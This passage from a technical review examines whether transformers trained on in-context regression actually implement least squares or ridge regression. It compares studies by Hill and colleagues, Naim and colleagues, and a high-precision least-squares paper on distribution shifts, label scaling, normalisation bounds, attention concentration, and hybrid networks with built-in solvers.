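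Garg and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to perform linear regression with some generality. Their results support this for modest shifts, but the tests with tripled inputs and task vectors show a limit.

### Training on half of the input space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested a larger shift in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless 20-dimensional prompts whose inputs all came from a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested it on inputs from the perpendicular subspace and from the full space. The perpendicular prompts are rotated versions of the training prompts, so OLS handles them equally well. The transformer did well in the training subspace and much worse outside it.

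Hill and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the network runs OLS but ignores the unfamiliar part of each input. They gradually mixed the two kinds of inputs and compared the network with OLS on inputs projected onto the training subspace. The network's errors did not match this baseline either.

However, part of the failure could arise before the regression. The network first multiplies each input by a learned matrix, and inputs from the training subspace barely constrain how this matrix encodes the perpendicular directions. Even if the later layers ran perfect least squares on the encoded inputs, an arbitrary encoding of those directions could ruin the result. This would also explain why the network of Garg and colleagues, which had trained on all 20 dimensions, did well on inputs from random 10-dimensional subspaces, with an error of 0.0014 after 20 examples.

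In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues restricted the task vectors instead of the inputs, and the network again did badly on tasks from the perpendicular subspace. Here, the Bayes-optimal predictor would fail too, because it assigns no probability to task vectors outside the training subspace, so its estimate always lies inside that subspace. The network's implied weights followed this pattern, averaging 0.35 in length inside the subspace and 0.04 perpendicular to it. So this experiment is evidence against the network using OLS, but not against it using an optimal formula for the restricted tasks.

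The researchers also found that the network's final hidden states can indicate when a prompt is unfamiliar. For prompts like those in training, most of the variation lay along the same two directions. A statistical test based on these directions accepted about 94% of prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a network trained on the full space, the test accepted more than 90% of both. The measure also correlated with the network's error, so it could help warn users when a prompt is outside the range a network can handle.

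### How the reference formula affects the verdict

Hill and colleagues also argue that transformers don't match ordinary least squares (OLS) even on familiar prompts. Once there were enough noiseless examples to determine the task vector, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS. But their ridge baseline's error was also several orders of magnitude higher, so a program that implements ridge regression would fail the same comparison.

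OLS recovers the task vector exactly from noiseless prompts with more examples than dimensions, while ridge with a positive λ always shrinks it. With 40 isotropic examples in 20 dimensions, ridge with λ = 1 has an error of about 0.004 on the scale used by Garg and colleagues. Their network's error was 0.0006, about a seventh of ridge's, but OLS makes no error at all, so how accurate the network looks depends on which formula it is compared with. The correct value of λ on noiseless data is zero, so OLS is the right benchmark for testing whether a network is optimal. But comparing a network with OLS can't show whether it uses some other regression formula.

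Hill and colleagues also trained a network on noisy labels and tested it on noiseless ones. The network performed about as well as ridge and worse than OLS. Garg and colleagues trained a network on noiseless labels, and it followed OLS at most prompt lengths when tested on noisy ones. Both networks kept the amount of shrinkage that suited their training data, as a formula with a fixed λ would. These results are some evidence that the networks learned formula-like rules.

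### Numerical precision and larger targets

In statistics, an estimate only needs to be accurate relative to the noise, but numerical analysts expect a least-squares algorithm to reach errors near the limit of computer arithmetic on a wide range of problems. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* applies this stricter standard to transformers, using noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions.

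The deepest transformers in the study, with up to 64 layers, reached a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁸. In the same 32-bit arithmetic, gradient descent can reach about 10⁻¹⁴. Going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference, whereas more gradient descent steps keep reducing the error until it reaches the limit of the arithmetic. A squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001, which would not matter in most noisy regression problems.

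The researchers kept the distribution of inputs fixed and made the task vectors, and therefore the labels, ten times larger. The squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about 10⁸. The larger scale accounts for a factor of 100, so the error relative to the size of the labels still rose by a factor of about a million. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps remained accurate to about the same order of magnitude.

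The researchers attribute part of the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent and Newton's method both require. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers only reached 10⁻⁶ when multiplying. They also prove that a single layer of softmax attention with one head can't square its inputs exactly.

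When the researchers replaced softmax attention with gated convolutions, which can multiply numbers exactly, and trained the network to predict the answer, its error was no lower than a transformer's. The network became much more precise only when they trained it to compute the gradient for a single step and reduced the randomness in training.

### Linear functions with larger coefficients

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2026) tests an even simpler task, fitting noiseless functions of one variable. For straight lines, the labels are a + bx, with x, a and b drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 in training. Two examples with different inputs determine the line. The 12-layer transformer had a mean squared error of 9 × 10⁻⁶ on lines like those in training, but 27 when the coefficients ranged from −10 to 10. Results were similar for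 polynomials of degree two to six.

For comparison, Naim and colleagues ran kernel ridge regression on the same prompts. With a polynomial kernel, its error rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 100, as expected for a method that is linear in the labels when the labels become ten times larger. The transformer's error rose by a factor of three million. The researchers also multiplied the labels of ordinary prompts by a constant. The predictions of least squares and kernel ridge regression stayed nearly proportional to the labels, while the transformer's predictions grew more slowly.

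The networks' failure to match ridge regression on these prompts has been traced partly to the last normalisation layer, which rescales the hidden vector before the network turns it into a prediction. If the layer's learned scales are all 1 and its shifts are 0, a vector with 256 entries has a length of at most √256 = 16 after normalisation. The prediction is a linear function of this vector, so its size can't exceed a fixed bound. Ridge predictions grow in proportion to the labels, so no network with such a layer can match them at every label scale. In the experiments, the networks' predictions also levelled off as the query grew, whatever the right answer was.

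The bound does not fully explain the errors under larger coefficients, because a network the researchers trained without the final normalisation made similar errors. They conclude that the original network was not just cutting off the output of a correct regression rule.

A simple calculation makes this conclusion less certain. In training, a + bx always lies between −2 and 2. Imagine a program that solves the regression exactly but replaces any prediction above 2 with 2 and any below −2 with −2. It makes no errors on the training distribution. The last column of the table shows its expected error for larger coefficients:

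| Largest coefficient | Always predicting zero | Transformer | Transformer without final normalisation | Least squares limited to ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 22 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 44 | 27 | 36 | 26 |

The limited program's errors are close to the transformer's, especially for the largest coefficients. Average errors therefore don't rule out a regression rule with a limited output range, and even a network without a built-in bound could have learned such a limit. A better test would use only prompts that have large coefficients but a correct answer between −2 and 2. With coefficients up to 10, about a fifth of all prompts qualify, and the limited program would make no errors on them.

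Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They trained a network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. If positive and negative slopes are equally common, as in the main experiments, the test prompts are mirror images of the training prompts and their labels have the same range. Least squares is equally accurate on both, but the network's error rose sharply.

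### Attention concentrated on a few tokens

Naim and colleagues propose a second cause in the attention layers. The softmax gives most of the weight to one token if its score is well above the others. With 81 tokens and a gap of 6 between the two highest scores, the top token gets at least 83% of the weight. The researchers measured how many tokens each attention head effectively used,

1 / Σ aⱼ²,

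where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. This number is 81 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single token has all the weight. In the first layer, the average fell to about 1.8 when queries were up to nine times larger than in training. A network that reads so few tokens in that layer may miss much of the information in the examples.

But these measurements come from prompts with larger queries and ordinary examples, whereas the main results come from prompts with larger coefficients, so the evidence that concentrated attention causes the main failure is indirect. Making the attention weights more equal did not help, even when the researchers trained a new network with this change. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the error for coefficients up to 10 was still about 30.

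The researchers also trained a network with neither attention nor normalisation. It encodes each example separately, averages the results, and combines the average with the query. Its error rose from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 42, close to the error from always predicting zero. The failure is therefore not specific to transformers, although attention and normalisation may affect how it happens in them.

Widening the training range helped much more with large coefficients, but it reduced precision on small ones. With training inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10, the error fell from 27 to 0.49 for coefficients up to 10 but rose from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.13 for coefficients up to 1. Training with a range of −100 to 100 gave errors above 2,000 on all the tests. Hill and colleagues also found that a network trained on inputs of three different sizes handled changes in scale much better.

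### Networks with a built-in solver

A test is more convincing if a network known to use ridge regression can pass it. Naim and colleagues built such a network by combining a transformer with an exact ridge step. The transformer receives the inputs but not the labels, and turns each input into 16 features. The network then adds a constant feature, fits ridge weights to the labels with λ = 0.001, and applies those weights to the query's features. Multiplying all the labels by ten therefore multiplies the network's prediction by ten, whatever features the transformer has learned.

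The hybrid's error rose from 0.0007 to 0.08 when the largest coefficient increased from 1 to 10, close to the expected 100-fold increase. It was less accurate than the plain transformer on ordinary prompts, but its error was more than 300 times smaller on prompts with the largest coefficients. The hybrid is a useful positive control for the label test because it shows that a network trained on small coefficients can handle large ones if it contains the right solver.

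The hybrid may still fail the other tests. Each example's features depend on the inputs that come before it, so reordering the examples can change the prediction. Rotating the inputs can also change the learned features. A network can therefore contain an exact ridge solver and still violate two properties of the ridge formula. The network that averages its encoded examples gives the same prediction for any order of the examples but fails the label test badly. Researchers can infer little about one test from the result of another, so they need to run each one separately.

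The high-precision least-squares study built in the solver differently, by training small networks to compute the gradient and placing them in an ordinary gradient descent loop that made the repeated updates. The networks reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹², far below that of the best transformers trained to predict the answer directly. On larger targets, the gated convolutional network's error rose 10,000 times less than the transformer's.

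The version with linear attention did almost as badly as the transformer on larger targets, and its updates eventually diverged. The loop used the correct update rule, and linear attention can compute a gradient exactly with suitable weights, but the learned part did not work well outside its training range. A built-in solver ensures the right behaviour only for the steps that are built in.

### What a failure shows

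Hill and colleagues conclude that neither OLS nor gradient descent can explain how transformers generalise. In related work, Naim and colleagues distinguish learning that works on the training distribution from learning that works for every function of the chosen type. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that these networks carry out a regression algorithm on any valid input, which is the strongest of the three meanings of "implement".

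One reply is that training constrains a network only on prompts like those it has seen. In the experiment with straight lines, exact least squares and the version limited to ±2 have the same training loss, so the loss does not favour the general method. Gaussian task vectors have no strict limit, but very long ones almost never occur. In five dimensions, the chance of drawing a vector at least ten times the typical length is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

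If training does not determine how a network behaves on unusual prompts, networks trained from different random starting weights should behave differently on them. Some evidence supports this. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a 2024 study of in-context linear regression altered prompts to mislead a model. The altered prompts often failed to mislead transformers trained from other starting weights, and they transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms. If all the networks had computed the same formula on these prompts, the same changes should have misled them all.

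This reply explains why a network may fail outside its training range, but it doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm within that range. It also doesn't mean that failure is inevitable, since networks sometimes generalise further than they need to in order to minimise their training loss. For example, networks trained on a long list of tasks can solve new ones.

A second reply is that a bounded or imprecise version of an algorithm may still be that algorithm. For example, the hand-built transformer described earlier, which Akyürek and colleagues designed to compute a ridge update, multiplies numbers with an approximation that works only when they are small. It gives 0.34 for 1 × 1. Such a network could fail a test with larger labels even though its designers know exactly which algorithm it runs.

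The closed-form construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* has a similar limitation. Its division by the input variance V is accurate only while a small multiple of C(u − x̄) stays far below V. When the two are equal, the query-dependent part of the prediction is 71% of the correct value, and it levels off for more distant queries. The paper says that queries outside the training distribution need further study.

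But this second reply is useful only if it specifies the limits in advance. The claim that a network computes least squares for labels between −2 and 2 can be tested on mirrored prompts, because their labels stay in that range. In the experiment with inputs between 0 and 1, a claim of this kind would have been wrong. Someone could then restrict the claim to positive inputs as well. If every failed test leads to another restriction, the claim is eventually reduced to saying that the network predicts accurately on its training distribution.
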